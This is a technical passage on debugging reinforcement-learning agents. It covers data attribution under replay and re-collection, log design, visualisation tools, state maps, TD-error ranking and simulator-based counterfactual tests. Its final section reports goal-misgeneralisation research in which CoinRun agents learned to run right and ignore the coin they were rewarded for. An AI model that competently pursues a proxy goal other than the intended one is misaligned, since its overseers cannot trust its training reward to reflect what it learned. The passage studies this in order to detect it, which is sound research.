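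In offline reinforcement learning, the two counterfactuals agree, so attribution means the same thing as in supervised learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves more generally that if later data don't depend on the learner, the re-collection effect equals the replay effect averaged over the possible later data.

### What a training log can reveal

Rege gives each update a weight, which is normally 1. A weight of 0 means that the agent had the experience but did not learn from it, as in the example with two arms. The influence of a record is the rate at which final performance changes as its weight rises slightly above 1. If c stands for one possible course of later training, then

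re-collection influence = average replay influence + Σ_c q̇(c) F(c)

where q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with the weight, and F(c) is the final performance after c. Suppose there are two possible courses, with final performances of 1 and 0.5, and raising the weight makes the better one more likely at a rate of 0.2. The added term is then 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Replay leaves this term out.

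This equation describes small changes in weight, but removing a record is a large one. In the example with two arms, suppose a record with weight w gives B an estimate of 0.4 + 0.6w. The agent then prefers B for any weight above about 0.17, so a small change in weight has no effect under either counterfactual. The agent switches to A only when the weight falls below that limit. Methods based on derivatives can miss such switches even if they account for re-collection.

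Rege also proves that replay can't reveal the re-collection effect in general, even with unlimited replays of every possible log. In his proof, the agent has a single internal number θ. Its first experience leaves θ at 0, and without that update θ would be −1. The environment then produces a 1 with probability σ(kθ) and a 0 otherwise, and this output is the final score. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

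With ordinary training, θ is 0 and the outcome is 1 half the time, whatever k is. Replaying a log without the first update gives the same score as before, because the recorded outcome determines the score. But if the data were re-collected without the first update, the average score would fall from 0.5 to 0.12 if k is 2, and rise to 0.88 if k is −2. Ordinary logs and replays look the same in both cases.

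Most reinforcement learning programs avoid this problem. The maze responds to the robot's actions and not directly to its weights, and the program knows the probability of each action. Rege shows that the re-collection effect is then recoverable from the distribution of ordinary training runs, by weighting each course of later training by

Λ = Π_s π′(a_s | o_s) / π(a_s | o_s)

Here π′ is the policy the changed agent would have had at step s, and π is the actual one. If the changed robot would turn left at a junction 60% of the time instead of 50%, a left turn there multiplies the weight by 1.2 and a right turn multiplies it by 0.8. The method fails if, for example, the training program chooses the next maze based on the network's internal estimates, using a rule the engineer doesn't know.

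Even where the method applies, the data may be insufficient. A training run provides only one course of later training from each point. The weights also become extreme, since multiplying 20 factors of 1.2 gives about 38, and multiplying 20 factors of 0.8 gives about 0.01. The method also requires that the actual agent had some chance of doing what the changed agent would do. In the two-armed example, the actual agent had no chance of choosing A after learning from the first pull.

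### When replay gives the wrong sign

Replay can even make a helpful record look harmful. In Rege's proof, an agent chooses between two arms. The better arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other does so slightly less often. The agent learns only from rewards of 1, after which it raises the log-odds of the arm it pulled by η/p, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability with which it chose that arm. It starts with a 25% chance of choosing the better arm, pulls that arm, receives a reward and raises the chance to 50%.

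Giving this first record slightly more weight would raise p, the chance of choosing the better arm, a little above 50%. If the agent then replays a second record in which it pulled the better arm and received a reward, the update is smaller because p is larger. When the second learning rate is above 1, the update shrinks by more than the extra weight had added, and the agent ends with a lower chance of choosing the better arm than it would have had without the extra weight. A rewarded pull of the other arm has the same effect, because a larger p makes the update away from the better arm larger.

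Under re-collection, a higher chance of choosing the better arm also makes the agent more likely to pull it next and become almost certain of it. If the second learning rate is 2 and the other arm pays 95% of the time, Rege's formulas give an influence of −0.012 under replay and +0.246 under re-collection. These figures describe the final probability of choosing the better arm. The effect on reward is far smaller because the arms pay nearly the same. (The paper's main text attributes the reversal to a zero reward that redirects the agent, but under its update rule a zero reward changes nothing.)

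The gap shrinks with small learning rates. For the same kind of agent, Rege shows that if every action probability stays between c and 1 − c, and the learning rate η is constant and at most c/(1 − c), the gap is at most

L N² η² / (16 c³)

N is the number of remaining rounds, and L is the largest rate at which performance changes with an action's probability. Halving the learning rate cuts this limit to a quarter but only halves a record's direct effect.

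But the limit guarantees little over long training. With c = 0.1, η = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 remaining rounds, the limit is 0.625, whereas the record's direct effect on the policy is at most 0.0025. The true gap may be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### Attribution within one round of PPO

Within one round of PPO, from one data collection to the next, the data are fixed. Hu and colleagues therefore apply TracIn to one round at a time. To explain a particular action a in state s, they use f = log π(a | s). To find out which records help the agent earn more, they use the average of

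log π(a | s) Â(s, a)

over the round's own buffer, where Â is the estimated advantage. They multiply the gradient of f by the gradient of PPO's objective, which training maximises, so a positive score means that the record helped.

One driving-simulation study traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential training records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic looked like. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, in which the agent was following another car. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and had no clear pattern.

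The most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. Hu and colleagues checked this on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a small icy grid with holes, by running many rollouts from each state and action to measure the true advantage. Many harmful records had large errors and an estimate with the wrong sign, so training encouraged bad moves or discouraged good ones. An engineer who finds this pattern should examine the value network, which supplies the estimates.

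However, the method judges the records using the same doubtful estimates. At the start of a round, the gradient of the return target equals the average gradient of PPO's policy objective over the buffer, so a record counts as harmful if it pushes the policy against that average. Hu and colleagues argue that the average is fairly reliable even if individual records are noisy. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but not if many records share the same error. If the value network misjudges nearly every record at a junction in the same way, their gradients reinforce each other in the average, and the one record with a correct estimate looks harmful.

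Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. The scores don't estimate what would have happened in later rounds under either replay or re-collection.

### Following a record across rounds

A record's effect can change sign over several rounds of training. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in LunarLander that seemed harmful within one round but helped the agent later. Scores from a single round also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

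Their method, RL-IF, estimates how removing a record would change the weights and carries this change Δ forward through every later update:

Δ_new = A Δ + B Δ_0

A = I − (η/b) Σ_x ∇²ℓ(x)

B = −(η/b) Σ_x ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

Here b is the batch size, x runs over the records in the batch, and P(x) is the probability of collecting record x. Δ_0 is the change at the start of the round, when the policy collects its data. The term with A describes how different weights alter later updates on the same data, which is the replay effect. The term with B adds the effect of collecting different data, which Liu and colleagues call the sampling effect. In the round that contains the removed record, B is zero because the policy has already collected that round's data.

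To test the scores, they trained PPO agents for two rounds, with a KL divergence penalty instead of clipping. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, they removed the subset and retrained 32 times, collecting new data in the second round. A good method should predict which removals matter most, so they measured the rank correlation between each subset's summed scores and the observed change. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the reported errors.

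| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Following a record through later updates improved the predictions, but adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to about 4% of the variance in the ranks, so an engineer shouldn't rely on these scores to identify the single record behind a behaviour.

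### Do theory and experiment conflict?

Rege shows that ignoring re-collection can reverse the sign of a record's influence, while in this test it made almost no difference. The results are compatible because the conditions differed. Rege's reversal needs a learning rate above 1 and an agent that becomes almost certain of one arm after a single update. The agents on Ant and HalfCheetah had a learning rate of 0.0001, and a penalty kept each new policy close to the old one. The test also had only two rounds, so a removed record could affect at most one later batch of data.

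Liu and colleagues also found a task, FrozenLake, where the sampling effect seemed to matter. The learning rate was 50 times as high as on Ant, and the loss surface was much less curved. They removed single records and used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removal. The correlation between scores and these estimates was 0.69 with the sampling effect included, 0.46 without it, and 0.54 for TracIn. But the last two correlations have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage of including the sampling effect could be due to chance.

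They also prove a limit on how much the sampling effect can add, but its conditions don't cover their test on Ant. The proof requires the learning rate to fall from round to round, and the product of the learning rate, the number of updates per round and the curvature to be below 1 in the first later round. On Ant, the measured curvature was about 2,400 and each round had at least 20 updates, so the product was at least about 4.8 (0.0001 × 20 × 2,400). The small sampling effect on Ant is therefore an experimental result that the proof doesn't guarantee.

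Neither paper tests a case like the maze robot's first arrival at the exit, where one record may change everything the agent does afterwards. Random subsets of 4,096 records mostly measure the combined effect of ordinary steps. Liu and colleagues warn that a small sampling effect "need not hold universally". Until someone tests longer training and rare discoveries, engineers have good reason to use replay scores over a few rounds with small updates, but no good reason to use them to explain how an agent first found a solution.

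### Filtering harmful records

Attribution scores can help improve training even if they don't explain it well. IIF, a filter by Hu and colleagues, scores the records in each rollout buffer and discards some of the most harmful before training on the rest. Training with it took 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Discarding records at random made training worse than standard PPO, so the scores are informative. However, Hu and colleagues used only three seeds, and they tried several discard rates and reported the best, which favours the filter.

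Liu and colleagues built a filter called RINSE, which works over up to five training rounds. The agent first trains normally, and RINSE scores all the records from those rounds. The agent then returns to its starting policy and trains again on the same data without the most harmful records. The table shows how much data and time each filter needed to match the performance of standard PPO, with standard PPO as 100%.

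| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE needed less data than standard PPO on every task but took more time on two of them, because scoring and retraining lengthen each round by 62% to 128%. These results come from only three seeds.

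RINSE's second pass uses recorded data, so within those rounds the replay effect is the right quantity to filter on. Its success therefore doesn't show that re-collection is unimportant. Filtering too much can also hurt, as on HalfCheetah, where discarding half or all of the records with negative scores gave lower final returns than discarding none. Removing a harmful record changes the value of the others, so the scores become less accurate as the filter removes more.

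### Replay buffers

Attribution is harder for agents like DQN that store old experience in a replay buffer. If a program makes one update with 32 records for every new step, it uses each record 32 times on average, at different stages of training. Removing a record also changes which other records those updates use. An engineer can look through the buffer for suspicious records (see the next section), but that doesn't show what the agent learned from them.

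Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) developed an efficient way to estimate how individual stored experiences influence agents that train from a buffer. Rege classes their method as replay if the buffer is treated as fixed. His theorems don't cover re-collection for these agents. To extend them, he would have to treat the buffer's contents as part of the learner's state and model two kinds of event: collecting a step and training on stored steps.

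### Results on language models

Both filters also work on a language model. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Each record is a prompt with the model's whole response, and a classifier supplies the reward. Their filter discarded about half the records, and training with it surpassed standard training in fewer than half as many rounds. Since each round also took less time, total training time fell to about a quarter of that of standard training.

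When Liu and colleagues trained the same model, it learned only slightly faster with IIF than with standard training, but with RINSE it reached the same test toxicity more than three times as fast. They discarded 10% of records with each filter, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier result, because discarding half the records also saves about half the time spent on updates. To check that the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy the training classifier, they measured toxicity on different prompts with a separate classifier. The model's text was also no less fluent or varied than that of a normally trained model with the same toxicity.

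The prompts in this task come from a fixed dataset, so training changes only the model's responses. The task therefore meets Rege's condition that the learner affects later data only through its actions, although neither group used his weighting method.

According to Rege, other methods for language models include I-PPO (2026), which scores whole responses in a recent rollout buffer, and CROPI (2025), which estimates influence from stored responses without generating new ones. RFT-Inf (2025) instead estimates how removing a training sample, such as a maths problem, would change the final reward. A sample's influence can vary greatly during training. The model can learn a lot from a problem it solves half the time, but once it solves the problem every time, all its responses earn the same reward and it learns nothing more from that problem.

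## Reading experience logs, episodes and maps of states

Attribution scores rank training records by their computed effect on an agent, but engineers also learn a lot by reading the records. To debug an image classifier, an engineer sorts the test photographs by loss and looks at the ones the network got wrong. If most of the misclassified cats are lying on sofas, she can check whether the sofas are causing the errors.

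She can do this because every photograph has a label. If the maze robot wanders for forty steps and runs out of time, she knows that the episode failed but not which turn was wrong. A sudden fall in the value estimate may mark the mistake, but bad luck or an earlier overestimate may also cause it. In a simulator, she can test a suspicious turn by restoring the state just before it and running many episodes that start with each possible action. This is too slow for every step, so she first has to choose which steps to examine.

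### What a log should record

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| The observation, exactly as the network received it | To check what the agent could have known |
| The hidden state, if a simulator provides it | To distinguish a bad choice from missing information |
| The probability of every action, and the action taken | To distinguish the policy's preference from exploration |
| The value estimate | To compare predictions with what followed |
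| Each component of the reward | To find out which behaviour earned the reward |
| The policy version | To reload the network that acted |
| The seeds of the environment and the agent | To replay the episode |
| The reason the episode ended | To distinguish a real ending from a time limit |

An experience log needs to record which version of the policy chose each action, information that has no equivalent in a supervised dataset. A bad action in DQN's replay buffer may come from an earlier version of the policy, before further training changed it. For a recurrent agent, the log also needs to include the memory vector at each step.

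Complete logs are large. In *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), a tool for inspecting agents with memory, an episode of at most 525 steps took up 30 megabytes on average. At that rate, a million steps would need at least 57 gigabytes. Deshpande and Schneider write the log in a separate thread to avoid slowing down training, and planned to let users record only noteworthy experiences. An engineer who records selectively should also keep a random sample of ordinary episodes. If she records only failures and finds a red door in most of them, she can't tell whether red doors are equally common in successful episodes.

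### Vizarel

Vizarel, a visualisation system by Deshpande and colleagues, links several views of the same log. The user loads a saved policy, runs some episodes, and opens panels that plot the observations, actions and rewards at each step beside a rendered image. Another panel shows the replay buffer as a two-dimensional map with one point per step, drawn larger when the absolute TD error is larger.

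Selecting points on the map updates the other panels. One shows the distribution of actions or rewards in the selected group, and another highlights the quantities that vary most within it. A third shows the episode that a point came from and plots the TD error at each step. An engineer could click on a large point, find that it shows a red door, and look at how the robot reached it.

The worked example uses HalfCheetah and DDPG, an algorithm that learns continuous actions from a replay buffer. Deshpande and colleagues took the wide variation in TD errors as a sign that the value network was overestimating, and suggested switching to an algorithm that reduces overestimation.

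The plots do not establish this diagnosis. HalfCheetah's physics is deterministic, so large TD errors show that the value estimates are inconsistent with one another. But the plots show absolute errors, which don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Even a large constant overestimate would barely change these errors, just as it barely changes the Bellman error. Comparing predictions with measured returns, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for DQN, would test the diagnosis directly.

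Deshpande and colleagues also expect the actions in a group of similar states to narrow to a single choice as the agent learns. A replay buffer is a poor place to check this because it contains exploratory actions and actions from older policies. The expectation may also fail under partial observability, where an agent without memory may do best by continuing to choose at random.

The paper walks through how someone might use Vizarel. It does not include a controlled test of whether people find more faults with the tool, or show that the suggested change fixed the HalfCheetah agent.

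### Other visual tools

*DQNViz* predates Vizarel and focuses on how DQN agents train, mainly on Breakout. It has four levels of detail, from statistics for the whole training run down to short segments of play. It clusters these segments and searches them for common and suspicious patterns, according to *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020). The replay view marks random actions so that users don't mistake exploration for a decision. The evidence for the tool comes from case studies with deep learning experts. In *ReLVis*, Saldanha and colleagues (2019) criticise DQNViz for being limited to a single environment with few actions.

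DRLViz is for recurrent agents that have finished training. Its main panel is a heat map of the agent's memory, with one row per memory unit and one column per step. Timelines below the heat map show facts from the simulator, such as whether a health pack is in view. Jaunet and colleagues tested DRLViz on an agent that had to collect four items in a fixed order in a 3D game. They gave three experts 35 minutes each to explore the agent's episodes, but one expert had designed the agent and the task and was their main collaborator on DRLViz.

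One expert noticed that the agent turned right for almost 15 steps to escape a dead end, and that it entered the same dead end twice. He concluded that the agent did not store dead ends in its memory. Another expert thought that one memory unit recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. This fitted the first episode perfectly, but in other episodes he found that the unit also responded to red armour. Jaunet and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses to test outside the tool. Editing the memory unit would be one such test.

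Derived measures in these tools can also mislead. DRLViz computes the "ambiguity" of a decision as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure). If an agent with five actions gives one of them a probability of 1, the variance is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.16. The ambiguity is then 0.84, so the agent looks unsure when it is completely certain.

*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) combines plots of states, actions, gradients and rewards in one report. It measures changes in behaviour on a fixed set of states, which avoids confusing a change in the data with a change in the network. For DQN, it applies softmax to the action values and defines confidence as 1 minus the entropy of the result, scaled so that the maximum entropy is 1. Kalra et al. argue that confidence approaches 1 as training converges.

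That isn't true in general, because these shares depend on the scale of the rewards, as they do in SARFA. If the junction has two actions with exact values of 0.8 and 0.4, the confidence is only about 0.03, even if the robot always makes the right choice. It would be about 0.87 if all rewards were ten times as large.

The CartPole demonstration also shows how easy it is to read a cause into linked plots. Confidence fell from episode 650, and gradients almost vanished between episodes 666 and 672. Kalra and colleagues blame the vanishing gradients for the drop in performance, but the drop began first. They did not run a user study.

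*ORCAID* (2026) lets a user set the state of an environment by hand and read the formula for the action in that region of the state space, though the agent may never reach some of these states. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots recorded states against their TD errors. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) lets students analyse the logs of agents they trained in a browser.

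User studies of such tools often measure opinions. *AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) reports that data scientists trusted agents more after using its interface, but this is an improvement only if the agents are trustworthy. It is better to ask participants questions with known answers, as *AgentGUI* (2026) did when it timed eight people reading language-model agents' records with two different interfaces.

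### When the viewer sees more than the agent

A person reading a log usually watches a video of the episode, which may show things the agent could not see. For example, a robot in a maze may see two identical openings through its camera and have no other clue to where the exit is. Turning right is then as good a choice as turning left, but it looks like a mistake to a viewer who can see from above that the exit is on the left. If the robot turns left, the viewer may think it knows the way when it is only lucky.

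DRLViz shows the agent's 90-degree view next to a map of its path, so a user can check whether the agent could see an item on the map at a given moment. Because the agent may also remember an item that has left its view, the user has to look at earlier frames too.

Even a video from the agent's own camera can show more than the network receives, because programs often shrink pictures, remove colour and skip frames first. For example, a full-speed video of Space Invaders shows lasers that Mnih and colleagues' agent could not see when it received only every fourth frame. The log should therefore contain the processed pictures, and the fairest way to judge a decision is to replay only those pictures, with the map hidden.

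An image can also leave out information that the agent receives. In a pendulum example from Deshpande and colleagues, the agent receives the pendulum's angle and speed as numbers, but a still image shows only the angle. The agent may therefore need to act differently in two states that look identical. Vizarel solves this problem by plotting the numbers beside the image.

### Maps of states

A log with 100,000 steps is too long to read in order, so many tools arrange the steps on a map. The usual method is t-SNE, which places points with similar activations close together. For each step i, it gives every other step j a weight that depends on the distance between their activation vectors x_i and x_j:

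p(j | i) ∝ exp( −‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i² )

The width σ_i varies so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The method averages p(j | i) and p(i | j), rescales the results to add up to 1 over all pairs, and calls them p_ij. On the map, points y_i and y_j have the similarity

q_ij ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

The algorithm starts from some initial arrangement and moves the points to minimise Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

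In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped 120,000 game states from DQN agents in this way, using the 512 units of the last hidden layer. They coloured the points by value estimate, time or features such as the number of bricks left. Clicking on a point showed the screen and a saliency map.

The maps revealed several faults. In Breakout, one cluster contained screens where the ball had passed through a tunnel that was not fully open, because of a bug in the game emulator. In several games, the first states of an episode formed separate clusters with wrong value estimates. The program fills the missing earlier frames with zeros at the start of a game, and Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead. In Pac-Man, states with a visible bonus box worth 100 points had low value estimates because rewards were clipped during training.

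None of these discoveries depended on exact distances. The map grouped the screens, and looking at the screens and their values revealed the faults.

Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map mean little. Suppose σ is 1 and, in the original space, one cluster is at a distance of 10 from a second cluster and 100 from a third. The weights are proportional to e^−50 and e^−5000, which are both practically zero, so they barely affect whether the algorithm places the second cluster closer than the third. If "red door" and "exit" are neighbouring clusters on the map, this doesn't show that the robot's network represents them similarly. The size of a cluster is also unreliable, because σ_i adapts to how densely the points are packed.

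The same caution applies to conclusions about stages of play. Zahavy and colleagues also grouped states automatically, using t-SNE coordinates and value estimates, and found few transitions between groups. They took this as evidence that agents divide a game into distinct skills. But their clustering favoured keeping consecutive steps together, and they removed transitions with a probability below 10%, so the method itself partly produced this result. None of 10,000 random groupings scored better, but random groupings are easy to beat. A map of the raw screens would be a harder baseline, since similar screens may form clusters even without the network's processing.

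Maps from different checkpoints can't be compared directly. Even with the same activations, another run of t-SNE may rotate the map or arrange the clusters differently. The agent also visits different states as it learns, and the network's activations can change without any change in behaviour. Suppose three pictures produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in two ReLU units. The first picture is closest to the second. If the first unit's output becomes ten times as large and its outgoing weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the agent acts as before. But the activations are now (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the first picture is closest to the third.

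To compare two checkpoints, the engineer can pass the same 2,000 reference observations through both networks and use the full activation vectors to find each observation's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If nine of the ten are usually the same, the two networks organise these observations in much the same way. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.05 neighbours per observation on average. A low overlap is harder to interpret, because rescaling like that in the example above can also cause it.

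She can also map the states instead of the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), which RLInspect uses for this, projects states onto the directions in which they vary most. If she calculates these directions once and uses them for every checkpoint, a given state always appears at the same place, so the maps show how the states the agent visits change between checkpoints. States that are far apart on such a map are also far apart in the original state space, but nearby ones may still differ in a direction the map leaves out.

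### Ranking steps by TD error

Steps can be sorted by TD error, much as photographs are sorted by loss, but random rewards can keep a correctly estimated step at the top of the list. At the jamming gate, the absolute TD error is 0.5 every time, although the value estimate is exactly right. Suppose the estimate for another step, where nothing is random, is 0.2 too low. Its TD error is 0.2, so it always ranks below the gate, even though it is the only step with a wrong estimate.

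The expected squared TD error has two parts:

E[δ²] = (Bellman error)² + Var(r + γV(s′))

The two parts are 0 and 0.25 for the gate, and 0.04 and 0 for the faulty step. More training can reduce the first part, but the second remains even when every estimate is correct.

Averaging the TD errors with their signs separates the two cases. Over 100 passes, the gate's average is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, while the faulty step's average stays at 0.2. In a large environment the same state may never recur, so the engineer has to group similar states or restore the original state in the simulator and repeat the step.

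The hidden state can show whether the randomness is real. Suppose the gate jams whenever a switch outside the camera's view is off. If she sorts the log by the switch's position, the +0.5 errors all fall on one side and the −0.5 errors on the other. The robot needs to see the switch or remember its position, and more training with the same observations won't help.

The policy's own random choices also produce TD errors. With a correct value of 0.6 at the junction, a left turn gives about +0.2 and a right turn about −0.2, ignoring discounting. These errors average to zero over the policy's choices, but a ranking by absolute TD error would still list both turns. Networks that estimate Q(s, a), like DQN's, avoid this particular problem because each action has its own estimate.

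A ranking by TD error can also miss serious failures. For example, the robot that has never found the exit has no TD errors.

### Summaries of episodes

To find out how an agent behaves overall, an engineer can watch a few clips chosen from many episodes. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips by the importance of a state:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A junction where left is worth 0.8 and right 0.4 has an importance of 0.4. A state where every action is worth about the same has an importance near zero. The algorithm runs the agent for 50 games and keeps the five most important states, with a minimum gap between them. It shows each state in a 40-step clip that continues for 10 steps afterward, so the viewer can see the result.

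The five clips may all show similar situations. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This leaves room for less important states that look different.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first study, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the beginning of play. If people chose correctly half the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

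Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Participants often described the best agent's early moves as risky. An engineer who watches only the first minute of an episode could misjudge an agent in the same way.

In the second study, with 48 people, participants again chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. They were no more confident, however, so confidence is a poor measure of how well a summary works. The more varied summaries helped most with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, where they raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2.

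These results show that summaries help people judge which agent is better. They may be less useful for finding faults, because the clips are chosen using value estimates that may themselves be faulty. Suppose one action at a red door always ends the episode in failure, but the robot's network gives every action there a value of 0.5. The state's importance is then zero, so the summary leaves out the mistake the engineer is looking for. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not identify important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

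They also point out that the worst action can distort the measure. A state with one disastrous action among many gets a high importance even if no sensible agent would consider that action. PPO's value network estimates V(s), not the value of each action, so an engineer using PPO needs an extra step, such as training a separate Q network or measuring the returns in a simulator.

Even a good summary can't show how often something happens. Five clips of 40 steps contain at most 200 steps from 50 games, and the algorithm picked them because they were unusual. If the robot fails in two of the five clips, its failure rate could still be far below 40%. To estimate the rate, the engineer needs a random sample of complete episodes. To compare two versions of the robot, she can look for states where they choose different actions. Amir and Amir suggest this may be more useful than summarising each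 version separately.

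## Testing an agent by changing its environment

A log can't show what would have happened if the maze robot had turned the other way. In a simulator, an engineer can find out by restoring the state saved just before the turn, forcing the other action and letting the robot continue to the end of the episode. She can also change one detail of the restored state, such as the colour of a door, and see whether the robot behaves differently.

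A simulator allows much more testing than a fixed set of photographs. A researcher can edit a photograph and check whether a classifier's output changes, but the test ends with that one output, and someone has to decide what the correct output would be. A simulator computes the consequences of each action the agent takes, so the researcher can judge the agent's behavior by the measured return instead of a label.

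### Bad decisions and bad luck

Suppose the log shows that the robot took a short cut over a wet floor, skidded and never reached the exit. The engineer restores the state before the short cut 100 times and forces the same action each time, with fresh random numbers. The robot reaches the exit in 90 of the 100 rollouts. The standard error of this success rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The robot was unlucky, because the short cut usually works.

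The short cut may still have been a bad decision if the dry route works even better. If the dry route succeeds in 99 of 100 rollouts, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. If the true rates are 90% and 95%, she needs about 430 rollouts per action for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When the routes differ in length, she should compare discounted returns instead of success rates.

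Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the outcome of an episode as c(x, Z), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here x is the starting condition, which the tester chooses, and Z is all the randomness she can't control. The probability of failure from a given start is then

f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1)

Restoring a state fixes x, but each rollout still draws a new Z. If the program also restores the random number generator's state, Z stays the same and all 100 rollouts are identical, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

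Rollouts from a restored state also share facts that the robot could not have known, such as which of two identical openings leads to the exit, so a reasonable guess may fail in every rollout. To judge the decision fairly, the engineer should vary these hidden facts between rollouts, in proportion to their probability given what the robot had seen. Here, she would put the exit on the right in half of the rollouts.

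### Restoring an agent's memory

For a recurrent agent, the engineer also has to restore the memory vector from just before the step. With an empty memory, the robot at the junction would have no record of the green lamp, and she would learn little about its original decision from the rollouts. An agent that receives several recent frames needs those frames restored, along with any earlier actions or rewards its network uses. To check the restoration, she can also restore the random number generator's state and run the agent again, which should reproduce the logged episode exactly.

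Changing the environment partway through an episode can make it conflict with the agent's memory. If she restores the robot at the junction and moves the exit from left to right, its memory still holds the green lamp, so a left turn only shows that it relies on its memory. To test how it handles mazes with the exit on the right, she has to go back to the start, change both the lamp and the exit, and let the robot drive down the corridor again.

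The same problem arises in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) criticises a test from the same year in which another group made the Go program KataGo play badly by adding two moves to a position. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the position, and the altered history implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move.

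### Changing pixels and changing the state

Editing one camera image to turn a red door green changes the network's input for that frame only, because the door is still red in the simulator. Changing the door's colour in the simulator alters every later frame consistently. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, and their tests on Breakout and Amidar changed the game's state.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example in the maze |
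|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Adding noise to the camera picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and state, but not the concept under test | Mirroring the whole maze to test whether the robot still finds the exit |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, state and, unintentionally, something else that matters | Moving the robot closer to a red door, which also moves it closer to the exit |

If the robot speeds up after the last of these changes, the engineer can't tell whether the door or the exit caused it. She could instead leave the robot where it is and change only the door's colour.

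### What the CoinRun agent had learned to do

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that has learned to go right behaves just like one that has learned to go to the coin. To tell the two apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents without memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

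The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a changed environment but pursues something other than the reward. If the agents had got stuck or died, that would have been a capability failure instead.

Return in the training environment could not have revealed the problem, because both ways of behaving earn the full reward whenever the coin is at the end of the level. The level generator varied the obstacles but always put the coin there, so testing on thousands of held-out levels would not have helped either.

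An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it by accident, so a raw success rate is hard to interpret. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it survived longer. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior.

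They also found that the policy and the value network had learned different things. The value estimate was highest beside the end wall, and in 950 images a coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was higher at the wall. Someone who had inspected only the value network would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

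Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a guide. How much variety an agent needs depends on the task, so the engineer has to test for it.

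### Searching for rare failures

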